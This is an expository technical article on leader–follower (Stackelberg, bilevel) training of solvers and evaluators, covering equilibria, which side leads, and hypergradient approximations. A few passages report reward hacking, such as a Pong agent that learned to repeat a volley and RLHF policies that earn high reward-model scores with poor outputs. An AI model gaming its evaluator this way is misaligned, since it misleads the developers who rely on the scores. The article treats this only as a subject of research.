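# Leader–follower (Stackelberg and bilevel) training of a solver and its evaluator, and where it converges

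## What does it mean to train a solver and its evaluator as leader and follower?

Leader–follower training (also called Stackelberg or bilevel training) is a way of describing, and sometimes designing, machine-learning systems in which a solver and its evaluator learn together. The solver produces answers or actions, the evaluator scores them, and the solver learns from the scores. Because the evaluator is also learning, often from the solver's output, neither has a fixed target. In the leader–follower description, one of the two is the leader and chooses first, taking into account how the other, the follower, will react. The idea comes from 1930s economics, and the mathematics comes from the branch of optimisation that deals with nested problems. The main questions are how the leader should allow for the follower's reaction and whether training converges.

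### Policy and reward model, actor and critic, generator and discriminator

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from numerical rewards for its actions, and its policy is its rule for choosing actions. For many tasks nobody can write the reward down, so Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned it from human judgments. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the policy at work and fitted a reward model to the people's choices. While the policy trained to maximise the reward this model predicted, people kept judging new clips, and their choices kept updating the model. Developers of language models use the same method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When they keep retraining the reward model on outputs of the current policy, the procedure is called iterative RLHF.

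The evaluator can output text instead of a number. In *EvoLM* (2026), a language model writes a rubric for each question, and a frozen judge model grades answers against it. Training alternates between the answering policy and the rubric writer, with a fixed number of steps for each. The training procedure builds preference pairs from the policy's latest answers and trains the rubric writer on them.

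The actor and critic in reinforcement learning are an older pair of this kind. The actor is the policy, and the critic predicts how much reward will follow from a given action. *Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021) describes the actor as shifting towards actions for which the critic predicts high reward, while the critic reduces the squared gap between its predictions and the current actor's returns. Each change in the actor changes those returns, so the critic's target moves.

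The third pair comes from image generation. A generator turns random noise into images, and a discriminator classifies images as real or generated. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), where they compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police.

Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, pointed out that actors and generators are both solvers that learn only from an evaluator's signal. Only the evaluator has direct access to the outside information, whether that is rewards or real images, so any error in the evaluator passes to the solver. The same is true of a policy trained with a reward model, where the outside information is human judgments.

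### From one objective to two

An objective is a number that training tries to lower (a loss, also called a cost) or raise (a reward). A reward with its sign flipped is a loss, so we can discuss only losses. The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each adjustable parameter rises. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step the other way, and the learning rate sets the step's size. Descent stops at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. This may be the bottom of a valley, a hilltop, or a saddle, which rises in one direction and falls in another. The Hessian, the table of second derivatives, measures how the slope changes, which is usually enough to distinguish these cases. If the curvature is positive in every direction, the point is a local minimum.

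Strong convexity is the stricter condition that the curvature stays above some fixed positive number everywhere. For example, y² is strongly convex because its curvature is 2 everywhere, but y⁴ is not, because its curvature is zero at y = 0. A strongly convex cost has exactly one minimum and no other stationary point, so cos y, which has infinitely many minima, is not strongly convex either.

With two learning parts there are two costs, and each depends on both sets of parameters. Call the leader's parameters x and its cost f(x, y), and the follower's parameters y and its cost g(x, y). Neither player can set the other's parameters. For this reason, Goodfellow argued in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the situation is more naturally a game than an optimisation problem. The follower's best response to x is the y that makes g smallest for that x. If g is strongly convex in y there is exactly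 one, written y*(x). The leader's task is then a bilevel problem:

minimise f(x, y) over x, where y minimises g(x, y) for that x.

The leader's choice of x is the upper level, and the follower's choice of y is the lower level. Substituting the follower's best response y*(x) into the leader's objective f gives the hyper-objective, F(x) = f(x, y*(x)), which depends on x alone. Minimising F is an ordinary minimisation problem, except that computing F at any point requires solving the follower's whole problem first.

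Much of this analysis depends on the follower having a single best response, which a strongly convex loss guarantees. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, assume such a loss for the reward model and call this a crucial structural requirement. According to Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, many convergence proofs make the same assumption about the lower-level problem, although many real machine-learning problems violate it.

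The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described the leader–follower arrangement in *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (1934), a book on market structure, for firms that choose how much to produce. Suppose two firms make the same good at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same moment, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one commits first, it makes 6 units and earns 18, while its rival's best reply is to make 3 units and earn 9. Operations researchers later studied the same structure as constrained optimisation, with one problem nested in the constraints of another. Bracken and McGill worked out when these nested programs are convex, and so comparatively easy to solve, in *Mathematical Programs with Optimization Problems in the Constraints* (1973).

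### Nash and Stackelberg equilibrium

When the two firms produce 4 units each, they are at a Nash equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing only its own choice. The outcome with 6 and 3 units is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader makes its best choice given that the follower will best-respond, and the follower then does so. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) defines both formally, along with local versions that compare a point only with nearby points. For neural networks, we can usually hope to verify only the local versions.

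When the follower has a single best response to each choice, the leader does at least as well as it would in a Nash equilibrium. If it made its Nash choice, the follower would respond with its own, and the leader would get its Nash outcome. The Stackelberg choice is the leader's best option overall, so it can't be worse than that.

In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) describes a game in which commitment can raise the leader's payoff from 2 to 3.5. The leader's first action earns it 2 if the follower takes its first action and 4 if the follower takes its second. The leader's second action earns it 1 or 3 in the same two cases. The leader's first action is better whatever the follower does, so without commitment the leader plays it. The follower earns 1 for matching the leader's action and 0 otherwise, so it matches, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead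 commits to choosing its action by a fair coin toss, the follower becomes indifferent between its own actions. If it breaks the tie in the leader's favour, it takes its second action, and the leader gets 3.5 on average. The gain depends on the follower seeing the commitment.

A game is zero-sum if one player's loss is the other's gain (g = −f), and general-sum if that restriction is dropped. The original game between generator and discriminator is zero-sum. In practice, as Pfau and Vinyals explain, people usually modify the generator's cost so that it still has a useful gradient when the discriminator is winning, which makes the game general-sum. An actor and critic are not opponents in this sense, because the critic's cost measures the accuracy of its predictions, and the critic doesn't gain when the actor does badly. The same is true of a reward model fitted to human choices.

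Garrido-Merchán notes that the order of moves does not affect the value of a zero-sum game if the players may randomise. Without randomisation, the order can decide who wins. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, whoever has to show a coin first loses. A neural network in training has one definite setting of its weights, so the order can matter even when the solver and evaluator are strictly adversarial.

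Nash and Stackelberg equilibria both appear in current work on language models, but the players are not always a solver and an evaluator. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a survey by Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), shows that much of the research on Nash equilibria concerns two policies that compete to produce the preferred answer. A learned preference model determines which answer is preferred, but it is not a player. The survey uses the Stackelberg formulation when the players move in sequence.

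### The difference in numbers

Two one-parameter costs are enough to separate the two equilibria:

f(x, y) = ½(x − 2)² + ½y² for the leader,

g(x, y) = ½(y − x)² for the follower.

The leader's cost is lowest at x = 2 and y = 0. The follower's cost is strongly convex in y, with curvature 1, and its slope in y is y − x. The slope is zero only at y = x, so the follower's best response is y*(x) = x.

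If the leader treats y as a constant, the slope of its loss is x − 2. This is the myopic gradient, which leaves out the follower's reaction. The slope is zero at x = 2, the follower moves to y = 2, and the leader's loss is ½·0² + ½·2² = 2. Neither player can improve by moving alone, so (2, 2) is a Nash equilibrium.

A leader that anticipates the reaction substitutes y = x into its cost and gets F(x) = ½(x − 2)² + ½x². The full slope, called the hypergradient, is now 2x − 2, which is zero at x = 1. The follower moves to y = 1, and the leader's cost is ½ + ½ = 1, half what it was before. This is the Stackelberg equilibrium, and the follower's cost is zero at both points. The two slopes differ by x, which is the effect that x has on the leader's cost through y. For real networks, this extra term takes the most computation.

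The point (1, 1) is not a Nash equilibrium, because with y held at 1 the leader could move to x = 2 and cut its loss from 1 to ½. But the follower would then move y to 2, which would raise the leader's loss to 2. A myopic leader, which treats y as fixed at each update, makes this mistake in small steps. If both players start at 0, the leader's learning rate is ½, and the follower catches up after every step, then x goes through 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75 on its way to 2. The leader's loss goes through 2, 1, 1.25 and about 1.56 on its way back to 2. The leader reaches the best available point, x = 1, after one step but then moves away from it. With the hypergradient and the same learning rate, it also reaches x = 1 in one step, and it stays there.

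### Three questions behind the word "convergence"

A claim that such a pair converges may mean any of three things, and establishing one does not establish the others.

During training, the parameters may approach a single point or keep circling without settling. In a small actor–critic problem that Zheng and colleagues built, ordinary gradient updates reached the equilibrium, but only after much circling. Cai and colleagues distinguish methods whose average policy over the whole of training approaches an equilibrium from methods whose last policy does. Some theorems cover only the average, which is a weaker guarantee than a reader might assume. Points moving around a circle average to its centre, so the average policy can converge while the model the developer ends up with does not.

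Gradient training can settle at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium of the costs as written, because updates stop where both players' gradients are zero, and a zero gradient does not guarantee a minimum. Fiez and colleagues showed that this can happen with simultaneous gradient descent in zero-sum games, and that some of these points are Stackelberg equilibria. For example, suppose the leader chooses x to lower −½x² + 2xy − y², and the follower chooses y to raise it. Small simultaneous gradient steps that start near (0, 0) spiral into that point. But if y is held at 0, the quantity is −½x², so x = 0 is the leader's worst choice and (0, 0) is not a Nash equilibrium. If the follower instead plays its best response, y = x, the quantity becomes ½x², and x = 0 is the leader's best choice. In the running example, by contrast, the myopic pair settled at a Nash equilibrium that was not a Stackelberg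 equilibrium.

The costs f and g are only stand-ins for what someone wants, so they can't by themselves show whether that equilibrium is good by the standard people care about. Suppose the people who commissioned the running example only want x to be close to 2. Then the myopic end point is perfect for them, and the leader that halved its own cost has missed by a full unit. If they care about keeping y small instead, the leader's result is better.

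The gap shows up in experiments. When Christiano and colleagues collected human-style comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the policy maximised that part. This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score in ways its designers did not intend. Garrido-Merchán regards it as a follower's correct response to a leader's badly specified commitment.

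Fresh comparisons helped in Pong, but retraining the evaluator does not always work. Gauthier and colleagues found that a myopic policy in iterative RLHF can end up producing outputs that the reward model scores highly but that are poor by the true standard. They attribute this to the missing reaction term and argue that a policy that anticipates retraining does better. In their small-scale tests, the failure was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true standard.

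## Which of the two leads, and what decides it?

In the running example, x led and y followed, and swapping the roles changes the result. Let x be the solver's choice and y the evaluator's. The solver's cost is still ½(x − 2)² + ½y², and the evaluator's is still ½(y − x)². When the solver leads, the pair ends at (1, 1). When the evaluator leads, the solver's best response is x = 2 whatever y is, so the evaluator chooses y = 2 and the pair ends at the Nash equilibrium, (2, 2). The evaluator's cost is zero under both orders, but the solver's cost is 1 if it leads and 2 if it follows.

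### One pair, two nested problems

For a policy and a reward model, write θ for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward model's. Let J(θ, φ) be the average score that the reward model gives to the policy's outputs, and L(θ, φ) the reward model's error on data that the policy generates. If the solver leads, the problem is:

maximise J(θ, φ*(θ)) over θ, where φ*(θ) minimises L(θ, φ) for that θ.

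The reward model refits to whatever the policy produces, and the refitted model does the scoring. If the evaluator leads, the problem is:

minimise L(θ*(φ), φ) over φ, where θ*(φ) maximises J(θ, φ) for that φ.

When the reward model leads, the policy re-optimises for each candidate reward model, and the reward model has to be accurate on the outputs of the resulting policy. It can lower its error by inducing a policy whose outputs are easy to judge. When the policy leads, it can raise its score by producing outputs that cause the refitted reward model to score it higher.

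Both orders appear in work on RLHF. Gauthier and colleagues make the policy the leader. They credit this version to Makar-Limanov and colleagues (2024), whose *STA-RLHF* solves it with a heuristic nested-gradient method. The policy also leads in *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), but the follower is a worst-case distribution of human preferences. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) makes the reward model the leader and the policy the follower.

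The two groups find different faults in the same training loop. Chakraborty and colleagues object that the usual reward-model update leaves out the reward model's effect on the policy, and therefore on the data people give feedback on. Gauthier and colleagues object that the policy update lacks a term for how the reward model reacts to the policy. Each group restores the missing term only for the part it treats as leader, which is the reward model for Chakraborty and colleagues and the policy for Gauthier and colleagues. The loop doesn't determine which should lead, because once it is running, neither the policy nor the reward model clearly goes first.

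Zheng and colleagues' algorithm lets the user choose whether the actor or the critic leads, then updates the leader with the hypergradient and the follower with its ordinary gradient. They note that this choice can change the outcome of the game. Letting one part learn much faster than the other also makes the slower part the leader.

### What each order does to the training schedule

*A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar, 2020) uses learning speed to build an algorithm for each order of leader and follower. In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns a world model that simulates its environment, then trains its policy in that simulation. The world model predicts what happens next and does not assign scores, but it takes the evaluator's place here because the policy learns from the rewards it collects in simulation.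 The policy is trained to maximize simulated reward, and the world model is trained to be accurate on the real data that the policy collects.

When the policy leads, the algorithm starts each round by running the current policy in the real environment. It then fits the world model closely to the resulting data and takes one cautious policy step. When the world model leads, the algorithm starts each round by optimising the policy as far as possible inside the current model. It then runs this policy in the real environment and adjusts the model cautiously, in practice by training for a few passes on all the old and new data together.

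Both algorithms save computation by omitting the term in the leader's gradient that accounts for the follower's reaction. Both can therefore converge only where the two myopic gradients are zero, so switching the leader changes the path of training more than the set of points it can converge to.

On four simulated robot tasks, Rajeswaran and colleagues compared the two leader–follower algorithms with two schemes that have no leader. Both leader–follower algorithms learned every task with nearly steady improvement, and the policy-first version was faster. When both players instead took small gradient steps simultaneously, they eventually came close to full success, but slowly and with large fluctuations. When both jumped to their best responses simultaneously, they made no consistent progress. The researchers attribute this to the large changes, because a very different policy reaches situations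 that the world model has not learned to predict.

They also changed the conditions partway through training a simulated arm to reach targets. The policy-first algorithm recovered faster after they changed the length of the forearm, and the model-first algorithm recovered faster after they moved the targets to a different region.

*A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) applied the same two schedules to a policy and a learned reward. In imitation learning, a system learns from recordings of an expert without access to the true reward. Here, the reward function learns to rank the expert's behaviour above the policy's. With the policy as leader, the algorithm trains the reward almost to convergence on comparisons between the expert and the current policy, then takes a few policy steps. With the reward as leader, the algorithm also keeps the comparisons with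 all earlier policies, so the reward changes slowly. Again, neither version computes the reaction term.

Neither order was clearly better. Sikchi and colleagues tested both algorithms on five simulated bodies, with one expert recording for each body, and scaled the scores so that the expert gets 100. The reward-first version was ahead on the hopper (99 to 87) and the half-cheetah (101 to 94). The policy-first version was ahead on the ant (99 to 93) and the humanoid (97 to 94). They were about level on the walker. Each score is an average over five runs, and the policy-first hopper result had a standard deviation of 16 points.

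When conditions changed during training, the results looked like the reverse of the robot-arm results. The policy-first version adapted faster when the goal changed (the expert started hopping backwards), while the reward-first version adapted faster when the physics changed (the hopper became 20% heavier).

The two sets of results agree if we consider what each evaluator represents. A world model represents the physics, so its old data become wrong when the forearm changes but not when the targets do. A learned reward represents the goal, so its old comparisons become wrong when the goal changes to backward hopping but mostly stay valid when the body gets heavier. In both studies, the policy-first algorithm trained its evaluator on recent data and recovered faster when the old data had become wrong, while the evaluator-first algorithm kept the old data and recovered faster when they were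 still useful. Because the algorithms differ in both the order of play and how much old data the evaluator keeps, the difference in data alone may explain which one recovers faster.

### How update frequency fixes the order of play

The clearest result on what decides who leads comes from strategic classification, the study of decision rules that people try to game. For example, loan applicants may open extra credit cards to raise their credit scores. In the standard model, the decision-maker leads by announcing a rule, and people then adapt to it. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that who leads depends on how often each side updates.

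Their example is a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers do best to write emails that get past it as it stands. If the filter retrains every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers become the leaders and the filter follows. The current filter then hardly matters to them, so they do best to write emails that will get through after it has retrained.

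The formal model divides time into epochs. The slower player updates once at the start of each epoch, and the faster player then updates a fixed number of times. The agents, who respond to the decision-maker's rule, have a fixed pace, and the decision-maker chooses whether to be slower or faster than they are. Zrnic and colleagues assume that each player always has a single best response and that each order of play has a single equilibrium, and they prove separate results for a slower and a faster decision-maker.

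- **Slower decision-maker.** Within each epoch, the agents' average loss must approach the lowest they could get against the current rule. The decision-maker's loss after the agents react must be a convex function of its rule. The decision-maker tries small random changes to the rule and learns from the loss it measures after the agents have reacted. As the number of agent updates per epoch grows, its average loss over many epochs approaches the loss at the equilibrium where it leads.
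- **Faster decision-maker.** The decision-maker must converge to its best response within each epoch. Over many epochs, the agents must do as well on average as they would with the best fixed action, counting the decision-maker's reaction to that action. Their updates must also depend continuously on what has happened so far. Both sides' average losses then approach those at the equilibrium where the agents lead.

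Both theorems also require that small changes in the players' choices cause only limited changes in the losses, and both cover only average losses, not the players' final choices.

The decision-maker can do better as the follower, and the agents may prefer this order too. Zrnic and colleagues prove this for a linear regression, which we can reduce to one feature. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the true outcome equals the feature plus noise. The decision-maker predicts the outcome as a weight w times the reported feature. The agents can add a shift m of up to 2 to the reported feature, which raises their predicted outcome by mw without changing the true outcome. Apart from the unavoidable noise, the decision-maker's loss is ½(1 − w)² + ½(mw)².

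If the decision-maker leads, the agents use the full shift of 2 against any positive weight w. The loss becomes ½(1 − w)² + 2w², which is lowest at w = 0.2. The decision-maker's loss is then 0.40, and the agents gain 0.4. If the agents lead with a shift of m, the decision-maker's best response is w = 1/(1 + m²), so the agents gain m/(1 + m²). This gain is highest at m = 1, where w = 0.5, the agents gain 0.5, and the decision-maker's loss falls to 0.25. The agents hold back because a bigger shift would make the feature less informative and lower its weight. If they can shift by at most 1, both orders give the same result.

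Zrnic and colleagues also simulated a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, over 50,000 epochs with 200 fast updates in each. With a maximum shift of 2 and 10% or 50% of cases truly positive, both sides did better when the agents led. At 90%, the two equilibria coincided.

### When the training schedule assigns the roles

The decision-maker's rule scores the agents, so the rule corresponds to the evaluator and the agents to the solver. The solver leads when the evaluator refits quickly, and the evaluator leads when it refits slowly. Engineers usually choose update schedules for other reasons, such as stability or the cost of human labels, so they may decide which one leads without realising it.

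Published training schedules differ widely. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) alternates one policy update with a few critic updates, so the evaluator updates faster. The algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues instead makes several policy updates for each reward update. *Cooper* (2025) updates the policy and reward model concurrently, so neither is obviously slower. *RL Tango* (2025) alternates between training a language-model solver and its verifier, each for a set number of steps. Both step counts are adjustable, and changing them enough could reverse the roles.

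The number of updates is only a rough guide to speed, because learning rates and task difficulty also matter. In *RL Tango*, the solver's early answers were mostly wrong, and under the standard update the verifier quickly learned to call every answer incorrect, so the researchers had to give more weight to the rarer correct answers. A verifier can evidently fit the solver's current output quickly when a crude rule is enough.

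A system's training schedule may also differ from its stated order of leader and follower. Gauthier and colleagues justify making the policy the leader by considering a case where the reward model trains close to convergence between policy updates. But in one of their simulations, the policy takes 15 gradient steps each round before the reward model trains on new samples. Their corrected method adds an approximate reaction term to the policy's objective, so it doesn't rely on the schedule alone to make the policy the leader.

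Without that term, being slow is not enough to make a player the leader. The analogy with strategic classification is weakest here, because Zrnic and colleagues assume that slow agents learn from what happens after the decision-maker reacts, whereas an ordinary policy update is myopic. Suppose the agents in the regression example are slow but myopic. Because w is positive, a larger shift always seems better to them, so they go past m = 1 and stop only at the limit of 2. The weight falls to 0.2, the agents' gain falls to 0.4, and the decision-maker's loss rises to 0.40. These are the same results as when the decision-maker leads, even though the agents are slower.

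The example's benefit to both sides may not carry over to model training either. The agents in the example can only distort a feature, whereas a policy can also raise its score by giving better answers. Zrnic and colleagues compare the two orders only for linear and logistic regression, with simple goals for the agents. They also note that if both sides could choose their pace and both wanted to lead, each might keep slowing down until they stopped interacting. A training pipeline avoids this contest because one team sets both speeds. But an order that raises the policy's score and lowers the evaluator's error could still produce worse answers for that team.

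## How does a leader compute its influence on the follower?

The reaction term that the myopic gradient leaves out has an exact formula, but evaluating it directly for a neural network takes too much computation. Practical methods approximate the term, and each approximation shifts the point where the leader stops.

### Deriving the hypergradient

The leader needs the slope of its hyper-objective, F(x) = f(x, y*(x)). Changing x changes F directly, because x appears in f, and indirectly, because the follower's best response moves. The chain rule adds the two effects:

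dF/dx = ∇x f + (dy*/dx)ᵀ ∇y f.

Here ∇x f is the gradient of f in x with y held still, which is the myopic gradient, and ∇y f is the gradient in y with x held still. The unknown part is dy*/dx, the rate at which each follower parameter moves as each leader parameter moves. (The ᵀ swaps rows and columns so that the sizes match. It does nothing when x and y are single numbers.)

The follower's own optimality supplies the unknown. At the best response, the follower's loss has zero slope in y:

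∇y g(x, y*(x)) = 0.

This holds for every x, so the left-hand side stays at zero as x changes, and its derivative in x must also be zero. Since x again enters both directly and through y*, that derivative has two parts:

∇²yx g + ∇²yy g · dy*/dx = 0.

The first part, ∇²yx g, measures how the follower's slope changes when the leader moves. The matrix ∇²yy g is the follower's Hessian. Solving for the unknown gives

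dy*/dx = −(∇²yy g)⁻¹ ∇²yx g,

and substituting this into the chain rule gives the hypergradient:

dF/dx = ∇x f − (∇²yx g)ᵀ (∇²yy g)⁻¹ ∇y f.

The inverse Hessian converts a change in the follower's gradient into a change in its best response. Where the follower's loss is flat, a small change in the gradient moves the best response a long way. The implicit function theorem justifies the derivation if g has continuous second derivatives and the Hessian is invertible at the best response (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026, *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*). A follower with a strongly convex loss meets the second condition, but one with many equally good responses may not.

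In the running example, the follower's slope is y − x. Its derivative is 1 with respect to y and −1 with respect to x, so dy*/dx = −(1)⁻¹ · (−1) = 1. The leader's gradients are ∇x f = x − 2 and ∇y f = y, and y equals x at the best response. The hypergradient is therefore (x − 2) + 1 · x = 2x − 2, the same slope that direct substitution gave.

In a zero-sum game, the correction is zero once the follower has fully responded, because ∇y f = −∇y g and ∇y g is zero at the best response. For a generator trained against a fully trained discriminator under the original zero-sum objective, the myopic gradient therefore equals the full gradient. The correction matters when the discriminator is only partly trained, and in general-sum pairs such as a policy and a reward model.

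At the other extreme, the myopic gradient can be zero everywhere. Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, call such games "pure-response". Their example is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that appears in the training loss but not in the validation loss that developers want to lower. The strength of the penalty therefore affects the validation loss only through the trained weights. An evaluator that leads also has a zero myopic gradient if its objective depends only on how the resulting policy behaves.

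### Solving a linear system instead of inverting the Hessian

A follower with a million parameters has a Hessian with 10¹² entries, and inverting it takes about 10¹⁸ operations. Implicit differentiation avoids this because the formula needs only the product v = (∇²yy g)⁻¹ ∇y f, which is the solution of the linear system

∇²yy g · v = ∇y f.

Software can multiply a Hessian by a vector without storing the Hessian, using about as much computation as a gradient requires. An iterative linear solver needs only these products. Influence functions, which estimate how a single training example affects a trained model, rely on the same calculation.

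Conjugate gradients is the classic solver. Each iteration uses one Hessian–vector product and searches in a direction that doesn't undo earlier progress. In the running example, where the Hessian is the number 1, it finds the exact answer in one iteration. *On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation* (Grazzi, Franceschi and colleagues, 2020) found it the most efficient of several methods, assuming that every follower step shrinks the distance to the best response by a fixed factor.

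Neural networks are less favourable because their curvature is often thousands of times larger in some directions than in others. The solver then needs many iterations, and rounding errors build up. *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2026) measured the solver's error on 100 small networks. The average error was consistently outside the interquartile range, which suggests that a few of the errors were very large.

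A Neumann series replaces the inverse of a matrix H with a sum:

H⁻¹ = α[I + (I − αH) + (I − αH)² + …],

where I is the identity matrix and α is a small positive number. Each extra term costs one Hessian–vector product. With H = 1 and α = 0.1, the first K terms add up to 1 − 0.9ᴷ, which is 0.41 for K = 5 and 0.88 for K = 20. The true inverse is 1. Convergence is much slower in flat directions. If the curvature is 0.01, 20 terms recover only 2% of the inverse. A larger α would help there, but the series diverges if α exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature. A short series therefore underestimates the reaction most in the directions where the follower is easiest to move.

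According to Liao and colleagues, people who work with large models often go further and replace the Hessian with the identity matrix. This is exact in the running example, but it fails if we multiply the follower's loss by 4. The follower's best response is still y = x, so the leader should still choose x = 1. But the mixed derivative is now −4, and because the shortcut doesn't divide by the Hessian, it estimates dy*/dx as 4 instead of 1. The leader then stops at x = 2/(1 + 4) = 0.4.

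Liao and colleagues instead use KFAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each layer separately. It approximates the layer's curvature matrix from two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights, so its full curvature matrix would have about 348 billion entries. The two small matrices have 589,824 entries each, and inverting them takes little compute. In tests on models up to the size of BERT, a 2018 language model, KFAC gave a better trade-off between performance and running time than conjugate gradients or Neumann series.

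Most of the curvature in a trained network lies in relatively few directions, so the Nyström method can approximate the Hessian from a small number of its columns. In *Nyström Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation*, Hataya and Yamada (2023) choose k columns at random, build the approximation from them, and add a small constant ρ to its diagonal (damping) so that it can be inverted. An algebraic identity means that only a k × k matrix has to be inverted. Storing the columns takes k times the memory of the follower's parameters, but a slower version uses less by processing them in smaller groups.

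Their error bound is proportional to E/(ρ(ρ + E)), where E is the size of the part of the Hessian that the chosen columns miss. The bound goes to zero as E does, but it only measures the estimate against the damped inverse, and damping adds another error. In the running example, damping of ρ = 0.1 changes dy*/dx from 1 to 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91, so the leader stops at 1.05 even if the columns capture the Hessian perfectly.

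All these methods also assume the follower has reached its best response. In practice, the leader evaluates the formula at the follower's current strategy. Fiez and colleagues deal with this by having the follower learn faster than the leader, so that it stays close to its best response.

### Differentiating through the follower's training

Unrolling treats K training steps of the follower as one long calculation. It then uses automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients in ordinary training, to find how the result depends on x, so it needs no formula for the best response.

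Suppose the follower in the running example starts at y = 0 and takes steps of size 0.1. Each step replaces y with 0.9y + 0.1x, so after K steps y = cx, where c = 1 − 0.9ᴷ. The leader's slope is then (x − 2) + c · cx, which is zero at x = 2/(1 + c²). One factor of c appears because y has only reached cx instead of x, and the other because the derivative of y with respect to x is c instead of 1.

If the follower has already converged before the unrolling starts, only the derivative is incomplete, and the leader stops at 2/(1 + c):

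| Follower steps K | Leader stops at, follower starting from y = 0 | Leader stops at, follower already converged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 1.71 | 1.42 |
| 20 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| 50 | 1.005 | 1.003 |

The leader's best choice is 1, but a myopic leader settles on 2. With K = 5 follower steps starting from zero, the leader's loss is 1.51 once the follower has converged, compared with a best possible loss of 1. With K = 20, the loss is 1.02.

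The last column also applies to a Neumann series with K terms and α = 0.1. Lorraine and colleagues showed that, in general, unrolling K steps around a converged follower gives the same hypergradient as the first K terms of the series. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) repeats the derivation for arbitrary losses. Unrolling therefore has the same weakness in flat directions.

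Grazzi and colleagues bound the error after t steps by (a + bt)qᵗ, where a and b are constants and q is the factor by which each follower step shrinks the distance to the best response. For a strongly convex follower with a well-chosen step size, q = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. qᵗ falls below 1% after 23 steps when κ is 10, about 230 steps when κ is 100, and about 23,000 steps when κ is 10,000.

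Differentiating through many follower steps takes a lot of memory, because the usual form of automatic differentiation works backwards through the calculation and needs the stored result of each step. *One-step differentiation of iterative algorithms* (2023) counts one stored copy of the follower's parameters per step. For a follower with a billion two-byte parameters, 100 steps would take 200 gigabytes, whereas implicit differentiation needs only the final parameters.

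Long unrolling can also become less accurate. Each step multiplies the derivative by 1 minus the step size times the curvature, which is 0.9 in the running example. If the follower passes through a region where its loss curves downwards with curvature −1, the factor is 1.1, and 100 such steps multiply the derivative by nearly 14,000. *Bilevel Optimization of Topology and Hyperparameters (BOTH)* (2026) compares unrolled hypergradients with the true ones at 225 settings of the leader's variables, with 100 random starting points for the follower at each. The estimates agreed well at first but worsened as the number of steps grew, and eventually they were several orders of magnitude too large. *BOTH* attributes this to the long products of matrices. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* describes the same dilemma for neural networks that learn to train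 other networks, where short unrolling gives strongly biased gradients and long unrolling gives exploding ones.

Despite these problems, unrolling can directly tune settings like the follower's learning rate, which implicit differentiation can't, as Hataya and Yamada point out. These settings affect how the follower reaches its best response but not where that response is.

### Short-horizon bias

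A leader can tune the learning rate of its follower, a network in training, by unrolling the training and minimizing the network's loss after some number of steps. A full training run is too long to unroll repeatedly, so the leader unrolls only a short stretch, and as a result it chooses learning rates that are much too small. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) named this error short-horizon bias.

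The cause is noise combined with uneven curvature. Training estimates each gradient from a small batch of data, so the parameters jitter, mostly in steep directions. Lowering the learning rate reduces the jitter immediately. It also slows progress in flat directions, but that effect appears only later.

A two-parameter network is enough to show this. In the steep direction, the curvature is 1, the parameter starts at its minimum, and the minimum's apparent position has a random error of variance 1 at each step. In the flat direction, the curvature is 0.01, the parameter starts 10 units from its minimum, and there is no noise. The avoidable loss starts at 0.5, all from the flat direction. The best learning rate for a single step is 0.01, and a rate of 0.4 would raise the expected loss to 0.58. Over 250 steps, however, a rate of 0.01 lowers the loss only to 0.48, while 0.4 lowers it to 0.19.

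Wu and colleagues ran a version with 1,000 parameters for 250 steps. The schedule optimised one step ahead finished with an expected loss of 63.86, compared with 42.19 for the best constant learning rate and momentum, and 4.25 for a schedule optimised for the final loss.

They found the same problem in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They tuned its learning-rate schedule to minimize the loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps, then trained for 20,000 steps with each schedule. The final training loss under the 100-step schedule was more than a thousand times the loss under the 20,000-step schedule, although the differences in classification error were less drastic. They had given the tuning ample computation, so the higher loss came from the objective of minimizing loss after only 100 steps.

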